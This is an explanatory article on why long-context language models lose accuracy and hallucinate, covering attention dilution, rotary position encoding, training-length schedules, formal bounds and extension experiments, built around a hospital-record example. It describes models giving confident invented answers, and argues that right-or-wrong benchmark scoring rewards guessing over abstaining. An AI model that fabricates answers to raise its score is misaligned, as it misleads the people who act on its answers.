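# Length Generalisation Failures and Hallucination in Long-Context Language Models

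## Context windows, length generalisation and hallucination

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues, and that its developer has then adapted to answer questions. The leading models accept inputs as long as several novels, so a lawyer can give one a whole case file, or a hospital clerk a whole medical record, and ask about the contents. Accuracy tends to fall as the input grows, which people often blame on poor *length generalisation*, the ability to stay accurate on inputs longer than those in the model's training. A model that has no answer to give also sometimes produces a *hallucination*, a confident statement that is false or that the supplied text does not support. Specialised vocabulary, such as drug names and legal terms, may worsen both problems.

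Suppose a hospital has a 300-page record for a patient who takes ostravidine, an invented name for a little-known drug. Page 64 gives the starting dose as 40 mg a day. On page 212, a consultant cuts the dose to 25 mg, and no later page changes it. A clerk gives the whole record to a model and asks what dose the patient takes now. This is a *recall task* because the answer is in the record, but the model must use page 212 rather than page 64. If the dose had changed thirty times, the task would be *state tracking*, which means working out a final situation from a long series of changes. The clerk then asks for the highest level of ostravidine that the laboratory found in the patient's blood, which the laboratory never measured. This is a *trap question*, one about something that is absent from the text or doesn't exist, so any specific answer is wrong. The right response is *abstention*, which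 here means saying that the record gives no level. A model's *fabrication rate* is the share of questions with no available answer to which it gives a specific answer.

### Tokens, attention and position

Models process text in *tokens*, which are usually words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives one token as roughly four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. At 500 words a page, the hospital record has 150,000 words, or about 200,000 tokens. The count depends on the model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* states that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words on the company's current tokenizer and about 750,000 on older ones. On the current one, the record is about 270,000 tokens.

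The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once, as stated by its developer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to "working memory", as distinct from the text the model learned from. The instructions, the record, the question, and the answer as the model produces it all count towards the limit. In a window of 200,000 tokens, the instructions and the record would leave no room for the clerk's question, and Anthropic's programming interface rejects an over-long input with an error. A window of a million tokens holds the record with plenty of room left.

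Most current models use a mechanism called *attention* to carry information between tokens. For each token, the model scores every earlier token, then blends in information from those tokens in proportion to their scores. To answer the dose question correctly, the model has to give high scores to a few tokens on page 212 and low scores to a great many others, including those on page 64.

Attention alone carries no information about order. Order matters in a medical record because bleeding before a drug is a different event from bleeding after it. A *position encoding* gives the model each token's position in the sequence. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them.

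### Short training first, long training later

Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute. If each token needs a score against itself and every token before it, a sequence of 8,192 tokens requires about 34 million scores. A sequence 64 times as long requires about 137 billion, roughly 4,000 times as many. Good long documents are also scarce. Developers therefore do most of the training on short sequences and lengthen them towards the end. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, describes this as more efficient than training at full length throughout.

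The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published an unusually full account of such a schedule in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest of its six models went through these lengths before the final round of training on particular skills:

| Sequence length (tokens) | Training text (trillions of tokens) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 15.10 | 89% |
| 32,768 | 1.09 | 6% |
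| 131,072 | 0.50 | 3% |
| 524,288 | 0.32 | 2% |

*Training length* means the longest sequence a model trained on at a given stage. This model therefore had four training lengths in turn, and it spent very little of its training at the longest. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a similar increase, from 8,192 tokens to 262,144 in four steps. Its developers added synthetic exercises to the training data by inserting questions and answers into long documents.

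The short-window stage of training splits long texts into fragments. Freeburg (2026) calculates in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that the 8,192-token window still used in most early training would cut *Moby-Dick* into 35 fragments. The hospital record would become 25 to 33 fragments, none containing both page 64 and page 212.

### Past the training length, and inside the window

A model may fail because the input is longer than anything in its training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) defines length generalisation using perplexity, which is low when the model assigned a high probability to the token that came next. Within the training length, the model's perplexity at each position, averaged over many texts, reaches its lowest value *p*\* at position *t*\*. The model generalises to a greater length *T* if this average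 is no higher than *p*\* at every position from *t*\* to *T*.

Recurrent models compress everything read so far into a running state of fixed size, so in principle they can process sequences of any length. In one study, when the training sequences were too short, perplexity rose sharply soon after the training length. Only about 500 further training steps, in which the model started from a wider variety of states, enabled models trained on 2,000 tokens to handle sequences of 128,000.

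However, a flat perplexity curve is a weak guarantee for the clerk. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu observe that a model would do reasonably well on long sequences even if it used only the most recent text, up to the length of its training sequences. A model that used only the previous 2,000 tokens could keep its perplexity flat through all 300 pages, but by the last page it would have no access to page 212.

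*Long-context degradation* is a loss of accuracy as the input grows, whether or not the input exceeds the training length. Researchers often measure it by the *effective context length*, the longest input at which a model still meets a stated accuracy threshold on a stated task. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted that most open models of the time had an effective length below half their training length. Llama 3.1 70B had an effective length of about 64,000 tokens, although it was trained at 128,000.

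Part of the explanation is that long distances between tokens are rare in training. In a sequence of *L* tokens, a distance of *i* tokens occurs *L* − *i* times. With *L* at 2,048, a distance of one occurs 2,047 times and a distance of 2,047 occurs once. Many training documents are also much shorter than the maximum. In the public corpus that An and colleagues examined, distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5% of the total at a training length of 2,048. They then trained two small models from scratch, one on sequences of about 2,000 tokens and one on about 4,000, and tested whether the models could find numbers planted in passages. The 4,000-token model reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But when the researchers compared the models by how often a given distance had occurred in each one's training,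 their progress was nearly the same. Training length is therefore a poor measure of how much training a model had on distances close to that length.

Later models also degrade. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found them less reliable as inputs lengthened, even on simple tasks. Anthropic tells customers that "accuracy and recall degrade" as the token count grows. But in March 2026 it announced, in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, that both models keep their recall accuracy across a million tokens. These statements are easiest to reconcile if models can now reliably find a stated fact in a long text but are still less reliable at harder uses of it.

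The advertised window can also be far longer than the training length. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives Llama 4 Scout a window of 10 million tokens and says that the model was trained at 256,000, about a fortieth of that. Meta openly relied on length generalisation beyond the training length, and supported the claim with tests of finding planted facts and predicting computer code. The hospital record is close to the training length. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that Scout's fabrication rate rose even well within that length, from 44% at 32,000 tokens to 52% at 128,000.

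### Why outsiders often cannot tell which failure they see

Meta disclosed Scout's training length, so readers can tell whether the model failed below or above it. This is not possible for most commercial models. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million-token window for Claude Fable 5.2 and the three other current Claude models, but no training length for any of them. Disclosure has been getting worse in general. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and companies were most opaque about training data and computing power. The Stanford research centre behind the index adds, in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, that many companies do not disclose basic information about the model itself.

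The product around a model may also prevent it from receiving the whole document. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* described a limit of 110,000 tokens for uploaded text. If a single document is longer, the product places the first 110,000 tokens in the context window and sends the full text to a search index, from which it fetches passages relevant to the question. The hospital record would be cut off near page 165, so page 64 would be in the window, but page 212 would reach the model only if the search found it. Other products shorten the input differently. Anthropic offers automatic summaries of the earlier part of a long conversation, and chat interfaces may drop the oldest text first.

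So a clerk would see the same answer, "40 mg", whether the input exceeded the training length, the model's performance degraded within that length, or a search missed a page.

### Unsupported by the document, or false about the world

Whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on what it is checked against. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *intrinsic* hallucination, which is inconsistent with the supplied input, from *extrinsic* hallucination, which is inconsistent with the training text. It treats factuality, or truth about the world, separately. In one of its examples, a model with training text up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that was false, but it matched the training text, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. The broader definition of hallucination does count it, because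 the statement is confident and wrong, and is the useful definition for a clerk who acts on the answer.

An answer can also be true but unfaithful to the source document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the input states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model replies with the correct year, 1998. This is a serious error in a hospital. If a record shows a dose outside the usual range and the model gives the clerk the textbook dose instead, it hides the unusual dose, which a doctor should check.

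Papers define the same hallucination labels differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for inconsistency with either training data or reality, two cases that Bang and colleagues separate. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the testers checked the answers against.

Many wrong answers are more ordinary. "40 mg" contradicts the record as a whole, so it is strictly an intrinsic hallucination, but "retrieval error" is a more informative label because the figure can be traced to page 64. "30 mg" doesn't appear anywhere in the record. A model may also find the right dose and then multiply it wrongly. A test that marks answers only as right or wrong doesn't distinguish between these errors. Trap questions are useful because there is no correct figure to find, so a model that gives a specific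 answer should have abstained.

### Rare words, unusual tokens and rare facts

The complaint that models struggle with "domain vocabulary" is ambiguous. The drug name ostravidine is a *rare term*, a word or phrase that seldom appears in a model's training text, so the model has had few chances to learn what the drug treats or its brand names.

A tokenizer might split ostravidine into *ost*, *rav*, *id* and *ine*, fragments that also appear in many ordinary words. OpenAI notes that spelling, capital letters and even a leading space can change the split, so a common drug name typed in block capitals may reach the model as an unfamiliar string of pieces. The split also varies with the size of a model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can use. The smallest *K2-Horizon* model has 64,256 entries, while the others in the family have 250,624. It therefore splits the same text into more tokens,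 enough that its developers set its first long training stage at 40,960 tokens instead of 32,768.

Finally, a fact can be rare even when the words in it are common, as with the aspirin dose set by one hospital's 1994 protocol. Bang and colleagues list such thinly documented knowledge among the sources of fabricated answers.

A rare drug name does not necessarily make the dose question harder. The model can answer without knowing what ostravidine is, because it only has to match the tokens in the question to the same tokens on page 212 and copy the number beside them. An unusual name might even help, since few other passages resemble it. Whether ostravidine is safe with the patient's other medicines is a harder question if the record doesn't cover it, because the model then has to rely on its training, in which the drug barely appears.

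### How each failure would look in the hospital record

Some of the labels below describe when accuracy falls and others describe the kind of mistake, so one answer can fit more than one row.

| What went wrong | Current dose (25 mg, page 212) | Highest blood level (never measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Input beyond the training length | Garbled text, or a wrong dose wherever the answer stands | Garbled text, or an invented level |
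| Degradation inside the window | "40 mg", though the model answers "25 mg" from a 20-page extract | "1.8 mg/L", though the model abstains on the extract |
| Product left out page 212 | "40 mg", the latest dose in the text the model received | "Not recorded", which is correct |
| Retrieval error | "40 mg", or the dose of another drug | Another drug's blood level |
| Calculation error | "25 mg", then 150 mg for a week's supply instead of 175 mg | Does not arise |
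| Hallucination against the document | "30 mg", a dose on no page | "1.8 mg/L, on 3 March" |
| Hallucination against the world | "25 mg", with a false account of what ostravidine treats | "Not recorded", with an invented normal range |
| Name split into unusual tokens | "25 mg of ostravadine", a misspelling | "No level recorded for ostravadine" |

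## Mathematical results on longer inputs and rare facts

Mathematics can explain some of these failures, at least in simplified models. The proofs about length concern the *transformer*, the design used by most current language models, which relies on attention and passes text through a stack of layers. The proofs about rare facts apply to any model that learns to imitate its training text. The two lines of work are separate, and none of the theorems shows that a longer input causes more invented answers.

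### Tasks a transformer can learn for every length

Under ideal conditions, a transformer can learn some tasks from short inputs and then do them at any length. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical learner that has the correct output for every input up to length *n*/2. The learner picks a transformer that accepts inputs up to length *n*, reproduces all of those outputs and is about as simple as possible, with few layers, small weights and coarse numerical precision. For certain tasks, once *n* is large enough, every transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs up to length *n*.

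The guarantee covers any task that can be written as a program in C-RASP, a very small programming language. At each position in a text, a C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add or subtract counts, compare them, and combine the resulting yes-or-no answers. One version can also check what appears a fixed distance earlier in the text. The language has no loops and no variables that a program can overwrite.

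A program can check whether a text has more *a*s than *b*s by comparing two counts. To check whether *ab* occurs anywhere, it marks every *b* that comes immediately after an *a*, then checks whether any *b* is marked. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a program for brackets nested up to four deep. It checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets never falls below zero or rises above four, and ends at zero. A model can also copy a text if no token occurs twice, by finding the current token earlier in the text and outputting the token after it.

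C-RASP cannot express *parity*, the task of deciding whether a symbol occurs an even number of times. The guarantee also doesn't cover copying a text with repeated words or adding two long numbers. In any task it does cover, the first half of an input of length *N* can influence the second half through only about log *N* bits of information. Doubling the length adds only a constant number of bits, which is too few for copying because a copy must reproduce every symbol.

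Another task outside C-RASP closely resembles the clerk's question about the current dose. The task is to decide whether the last letter other than *e* in a string of *a*s, *b*s and *e*s is a *b*. If *a* stands for a page that gives the dose as 40 mg, *b* for one that gives it as 25 mg, and *e* for one that doesn't mention it, then the dose is now 25 mg exactly when the answer is yes. The record in the example is an easy case because the dose drops to 25 mg once and never changes again, so a program only has to check that there is at least one *b*. If doctors moved the dose back and forth and some pages merely restated it, the counts would no longer be enough to determine the current dose. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this kind of state tracking, even though the rule is easy to describe.

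*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that a transformer may still be able to represent a task outside C-RASP, but its size or weights then have to grow with the input, and training tends to find simpler solutions that break at greater lengths. Small trained models have behaved as predicted in two sets of tests. Huang and colleagues tested models at up to three times the training length, and *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained models on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500.

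### How long the training texts must be

Huang and colleagues proved that a sufficient training length exists for each covered task, but did not determine that length. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first bounds on it, for transformers with one or two layers. For any long text, they construct a shorter one that contains the relevant tokens in nearly the same proportions. The trained transformer gives nearly the same output on both texts, and so does the correct transformer. If the two transformers agree on short texts, they must therefore roughly agree on long ones.

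For one layer, a sufficient training length is proportional to the larger of two quantities:

2^(*p*/γ)  and  *L*² Δ⁷ *V*⁶ τ² / ε²

Here *p* is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores, *L* is a measure of the size of the weights, and Δ is the length after which the position encoding repeats. *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, τ is the distance over which attention can depend on position, and ε is the allowed error. Halving ε quadruples the second quantity. Most *K2-Horizon* models use a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, for which *V*⁶ alone is about 2.5 × 10³². No developer could train at such a length, or would need to, because the bound gives a length that is sufficient in the worst case, not the shortest sufficient length.

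Yang and colleagues then proved in March 2026 that no such formula exists for C-RASP as a whole, even for programs with only two levels of counting. Suppose a formula gave, from the size of a program, a training length that is always enough. Any two programs of that size that differ would then give different answers on some text up to that length. One could therefore check whether a program ever answers yes by comparing it, on those texts alone, with a program that always answers no. But for any polynomial equation in whole numbers, Yang and colleagues can write a C-RASP program that answers yes only to texts whose symbol counts solve it. The formula could therefore be used to determine whether any given equation of this kind has a solution, and mathematicians have known for decades that no algorithm can do this.

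This result is consistent with the earlier guarantee, because each C-RASP task still has its own sufficient length. It also does not contradict the bounds of Izzo and colleagues, which apply to a different, smoother kind of transformer. But developers cannot have a general rule for when to stop lengthening the training texts.

By contrast, for transformers that round numbers inside the attention calculation as well as outside it, Yang and colleagues proved that a sufficient training length can be computed. This length grows exponentially with the size of the model, and in the worst case no shorter length is enough. One example is the task of checking whether a text contains at least 1,048,576 *a*s. The threshold takes only 21 binary digits to write down, but on every text shorter than 1,048,576 symbols, the correct program gives the same output as one that always answers no. Real training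 can't escape the worst case either, because their learner already has every text up to the training length and fits them all without error, and real training does neither.

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (October 2026) give error bounds that depend on the number of training texts as well as their length. They study transformers with rounded arithmetic and no position encoding, trained on random strings. They represent the difference between the trained transformer and the correct one as a machine that moves along a chain of states and never goes back. A short string may end when the machine is only partway along the chain, before the two transformers' outputs differ. If the chain has at most *C* steps and the alphabet has *s* symbols, each new symbol moves the machine forward with probability at least 1/*s*. Let *a* be the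 probability of at least *C* forward moves in a string of length *K*. With *N* training strings, the error on longer strings is at most a constant divided by *N* × *a*.

Suppose there are four symbols and the chain has ten steps. In the worst case, a string of ten symbols reaches the end of the chain only if every symbol is right, which happens about once in a million strings. A string of 40 symbols reaches the end more than half the time. Making the strings four times as long therefore cuts the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of more than 500,000. If the strings have fewer than ten symbols, no number of them gives any guarantee, and far beyond 40 symbols, extra length helps little. Small trained transformers showed the same kind of trade-off, in which a few long strings can work better than many short ones.

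This somewhat supports schedules like *K2-Horizon*'s, with 2% of the training text at the longest length, but it gives no way to calculate whether 2% is enough. Henry and colleagues say that their bounds do not yet produce realistic numbers, because the constants depend on how many different values the arithmetic can represent.

Real models meet few of the assumptions behind these results:

| Assumption | Results that rely on it | Current language models |
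|---|---|---|
| The learner fits every input up to the training length, at least approximately | Huang and colleagues; Izzo and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | No. They train on a sample, and imperfectly |
| Position encoding is absent, or takes a restricted form | Huang and colleagues; Izzo and colleagues; Henry and colleagues | Often not. Many use rotary encoding |
| Attention scores grow with the logarithm of the input length | Huang and colleagues; Izzo and colleagues, in part | Some do |
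| One or two layers | Izzo and colleagues | No. They have many more |
| Arithmetic rounds inside attention too | Yang and colleagues, for the exponential bound; Henry and colleagues | Yes, but finely enough to make the constants enormous |
| Training texts are random strings | Henry and colleagues | No |

The second row matters most for C-RASP. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the guarantee as applying to transformers with no position encoding or with absolute encoding, which gives each position its own learned label. The guarantee does not extend to rotary encoding, which most commercial models use. For those models, C-RASP is a well-tested but unproven guide to which tasks are risky.

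### How attention thins out

A different result needs no theory of learning, because it follows from the way a transformer turns attention scores into weights. The usual method, *softmax*, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to one. Suppose that one relevant token scores *g* points above *n* − 1 others, all with the same score *s*. Its weight is

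e^(*s*+*g*) / (e^(*s*+*g*) + (*n* − 1) e^*s*)  =  e^*g* / (e^*g* + *n* − 1)

Only the gap matters, since *s* cancels. The numerator stays fixed while the denominator grows with every token added. With a gap of 10, the relevant token gets most of the weight in a short document and almost none in a very long one:

| Input (tokens) | Weight at a gap of 10 | Gap needed to keep the weight at 0.73 | Weight if scores grow with log *n* |
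|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 10.0 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 (the hospital record) | 0.10 | 13.2 | 0.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 14.8 | 0.83 |

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that every attention weight in a trained transformer must shrink towards zero as the input grows. A trained transformer has fixed parameters and a finite vocabulary, so its attention scores stay within a fixed range. If the widest possible gap between scores is δ, no token's weight in an input of *n* tokens can exceed e^δ/*n*.

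That result concerns unlimited length and may not matter in practice at a million tokens. The third column of the table rises by less than five points between 8,000 tokens and a million. Veličković and colleagues measured the range of scores in two small Google models on a file of about 4,000 tokens. The average range across *attention heads*, the units that each compute their own set of weights, was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, too narrow to single out one token even in that file. But the widest range in Gemma 7B was 32.74, more than enough to single out one token in a million. A model with a few heads like that could therefore find a planted fact in a very long input, which fits Anthropic's report of steady recall across a million tokens.

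The hospital record is harder than the formula suggests because the distractors don't all score equally. If "40 mg" on page 64 scores as high as "25 mg" on page 212, neither can get more than half the attention weight at any input length, and sharpening the attention won't separate them.

Sharper attention delays dilution but does not prevent it. Multiplying all the scores by a fixed number widens their range, but the range remains finite. Veličković and colleagues also tried adjusting the sharpness to each input. In a small model trained to find the largest of up to 16 items, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384 items. They state that their theorem still applies to this method.

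Scaling the scores with the length of the input avoids this problem because their range is then no longer fixed. In the last column of the table, the multiplier is proportional to log *n* and equals one at 8,000 tokens. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that log *n* is the right rate in a simplified model of attention. If the multiplier is too small, attention spreads evenly and the internal representations of different tokens merge, while if it is too large, each token attends only to itself. They report that the Qwen models scale by log *n* and that YaRN, a method for extending context windows, scales by (log *n*)².

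*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the tokens as random points on a sphere in *d* dimensions and finds that the sharpness of attention must grow with the number of tokens *n* as *n* to the power 2/(*d* − 1). In 11 dimensions, attention would have to become 2.6 times as sharp when the input grows from 8,000 tokens to a million, compared with 1.5 times under log *n*. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) reconciles these laws by showing that the required rate depends on how many competing tokens score close to the maximum. A record full of similar dose entries would therefore need sharper attention than one with a single distinctive entry.

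Other designs replace softmax or restrict it. Hard attention gives all the weight to the top token, but it is difficult to train at scale. Local attention covers only a window of recent text, so its weights don't shrink as the input grows, but page 64 or page 212 may lie outside the window. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a function called α-entmax, which can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If a fixed number of relevant tokens outscore the rest by more than a fixed threshold, they keep their share of the weight however long the input becomes.

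### Facts that appear once in training

A *base model* is a language model after the first stage of training, before its developer adapts it to answer questions. It is *calibrated* if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear in real text about that often. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated base model must invent some facts even if its training text contains no errors.

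Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there exactly once. A statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing then implies that about 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text will be missing from the training text. To match real text, a calibrated model must produce unseen birthdays in about the same share of its own birthday statements. It cannot tell which of these are true, and each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

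Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ *r* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

In this formula, *N* is the number of training examples, and *r* is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions with exactly one answered example divided by *N*. *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. δ, used earlier for an attention gap, here measures how far the model is from calibration. With *r* at 20% and 100 million training examples, the second and third terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues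 also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about *r*, so the bound is nearly exact when there is enough data.

Calibration is a reasonable assumption for base models. If δ were not close to zero, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would improve its score on the training objective. Later training often disturbs calibration, as it did in GPT-4, so the assumption is a poor one for finished products.

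The bound depends on how often a fact appears in the training text, not on how common its words are. The 1994 aspirin dose is a singleton if it appears only once, while the standard dose of ostravidine is not if several sources repeat it. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a base model to invent facts that tend to appear more than once, or to get arithmetic wrong. They look for other causes of invented article titles, such as limited model capacity, since most real titles appear in many places.

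The bound also doesn't cover errors about a document in the input. Kalai and Vempala see "no clear statistical argument" that such errors must occur, because a system could check each answer against the source and discard any that fail. Both of the clerk's original questions are about such a document. The theorem becomes relevant if the clerk asks for the highest safe dose of ostravidine and the record doesn't give one, so the model has to answer from its training.

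Even then, a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it is very badly calibrated as an imitation of real text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which leaves open why models still guess after further training.

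Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucination mainly to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 30% chance of guessing a blood level correctly, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for abstention. Their claim that this scoring is the main reason hallucination persists is a plausible argument about developers' incentives, which the survey of benchmarks supports but does not prove.

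As a remedy, they propose printing a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the 30% guess would score −6 on average. They want to add this scoring to the mainstream benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the other benchmarks reward guessing. Trap questions change the incentive more directly, since abstaining on them earns the point even under right-or-wrong scoring.

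## Experiments that train on short texts and test on longer ones

The theorems describe idealised learners. To test real models, researchers train a model on sequences of a known length, or take an open model whose training length is public, and then give it longer inputs. This is the strict test of length generalisation because the inputs are known to exceed the training length. Most of the models have under half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), since a fair comparison requires training several from scratch.

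ALiBi, a position encoding from 2021, lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens so that a model can train on short texts and run on long ones. Other early experiments used addition and parity, which have an exact answer at every length. Most open models now use rotary position encoding (RoPE), so recent experiments are mainly about its failures.

### Rotary encoding and unfamiliar angles

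Attention scores an earlier token by comparing the current token's list of numbers, the *query*, with the earlier token's list, the *key*. RoPE divides each list into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. Before the comparison, it rotates each arrow by an angle equal to the token's position multiplied by a fixed speed. The difference in rotation between two tokens 100 positions apart is therefore the same anywhere in the text, so the score depends on the distance between them.

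An attention head that works with 128 numbers has 64 pairs, and each pair turns at its own speed. In radians per token, the speed of pair *m* is

ω = *b*^(−2(*m* − 1)/128)

where the base *b* is commonly 10,000. The first pair turns one radian (57 degrees) per token and completes about 652 full turns over 4,096 tokens. The last pair turns so slowly that it covers only 0.47 radians, or 27 degrees, over the same distance. At 32,768 tokens it reaches 3.8 radians, or 217 degrees. A model that trained at 4,096 tokens never met such an angle in that pair, so nothing in its training determined what the attention score should be there. In this example, 18 of the 64 pairs make less than one full turn during training. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, blame these unfamiliar angles for the sharp drop in accuracy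 past the training length.

Two well-known methods change the rotation speeds to keep the angles within the range seen in training. *Position interpolation* divides every position by the extension factor, which is 8 for an extension from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. *YaRN* slows the slow-rotating dimension pairs by the full factor, leaves the fast ones unchanged, and slows those in between by intermediate amounts. It also sharpens attention slightly.

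| Setting | Turn between neighbouring tokens, fastest pair (radians) | Largest turn, slowest pair (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Training at 4,096 tokens | 1 | 0.47 |
| 32,768 tokens, RoPE unchanged | 1 | 3.8 |
| 32,768 tokens, position interpolation | 0.125 | 0.47 |
| 32,768 tokens, YaRN | 1 | 0.47 |

Position interpolation makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. YaRN avoids most of that problem but distorts long distances. Attention heads that match content, such as the name of a drug, rely mainly on the slow pairs. After YaRN slows these by a factor of 8, a word 4,000 tokens away produces the same angles in them as a word 500 tokens away did in training. Gelberg and colleagues argue that no rescaling method can avoid this distortion, because keeping the slowest pairs within the range of angles seen in training requires dividing their speed by at least the extension factor. Developers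 therefore usually train the model further on long texts after rescaling.

A larger base has its own trade-off. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, calculate that with Llama 3's base of 500,000, the slowest pair makes about a hundredth of a turn over 32,768 tokens. Slow pairs like this keep the preference for one word over another stable at any distance, but barely distinguish neighbouring positions. Fast pairs distinguish neighbours well, but their fluctuations can reverse a preference, so that "chair" scores above "France" for a query about a country at certain distances. Wu and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, any one such comparison has a length beyond which RoPE cannot avoid both problems.

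### Steady perplexity and missing facts

Developers often check an extended model by measuring its *perplexity*. This is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

Perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens, so rare but important errors barely change it. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10 over the 200,000 tokens of the hospital record, and the last page repeats the dose of 25 mg. If the model loses access to page 212, the probability it gives to that "25" might fall from 0.9 to 0.001, but perplexity would rise only from 10 to about 10.0003.

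Gelberg and colleagues compared two ways of handling inputs up to twice a model's training length: applying YaRN without further training, and simply cropping each input to the training length. Both methods kept perplexity steady but failed to find facts placed far from the question. On the hospital record, a model that effectively used only the last 150 pages would still answer "25 mg", because those pages include page 212, but it would miss the starting dose on page 64.

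Models with half a billion parameters gave similar results at twice the training length. With RoPE unchanged or with position interpolation, the success rate was zero on all three retrieval tasks. With YaRN, the success rate was 17.8% when the question asked for several planted facts, but 0.5% when the model had to pick out one fact among others with different labels.

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu et al., November 2026) reported much better retrieval from the same method. A 345-million-parameter transformer trained at 8,192 tokens scored zero at 16,000 with RoPE unchanged. YaRN, again without retraining, raised its score on retrieving a single planted fact to 99% at 16,000 tokens and 44% at 128,000. If the facts were spread evenly, a model that cropped its input to 8,192 tokens would keep the fact in only about half of tests at 16,000 tokens and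 a sixteenth at 128,000. This model scored well above both figures, so it was clearly using text outside that range.

The training data may explain much of the difference. Hu and colleagues turned 5% of their training samples into retrieval exercises of the kind they later tested, whereas Gelberg and colleagues trained these models on ordinary web text. They also matched YaRN's extension factor to each input's length. Cropping therefore does occur with YaRN, but not inevitably. Even in the more favourable experiment, the model followed a chain of variable assignments only 21% of the time at 16,000 tokens and 1% at 128,000.

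### Removing the position encoding after training

A transformer can work without explicit position encoding, a design known as NoPE. Each token attends only to earlier ones, which gives the model indirect information about order. NoPE avoids the unfamiliar rotation angles that RoPE produces on longer texts, but NoPE models learn more slowly. Early in training, all tokens have similar internal representations, so attention spreads almost evenly over them. This makes the training signal that would teach a head to attend to, say, the previous token very weak, whereas RoPE supplies differences between positions from the start.

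Gelberg and colleagues therefore use RoPE only temporarily. Their method, DroPE, trains a model with RoPE, removes the encoding and briefly continues training at the original length. In the test at twice the training length, DroPE did best of the eight methods on all three tasks, with success rates of 28.0%, 41.6% and 23.3%, but it still missed most of the facts. ALiBi reached 5.2% at most.

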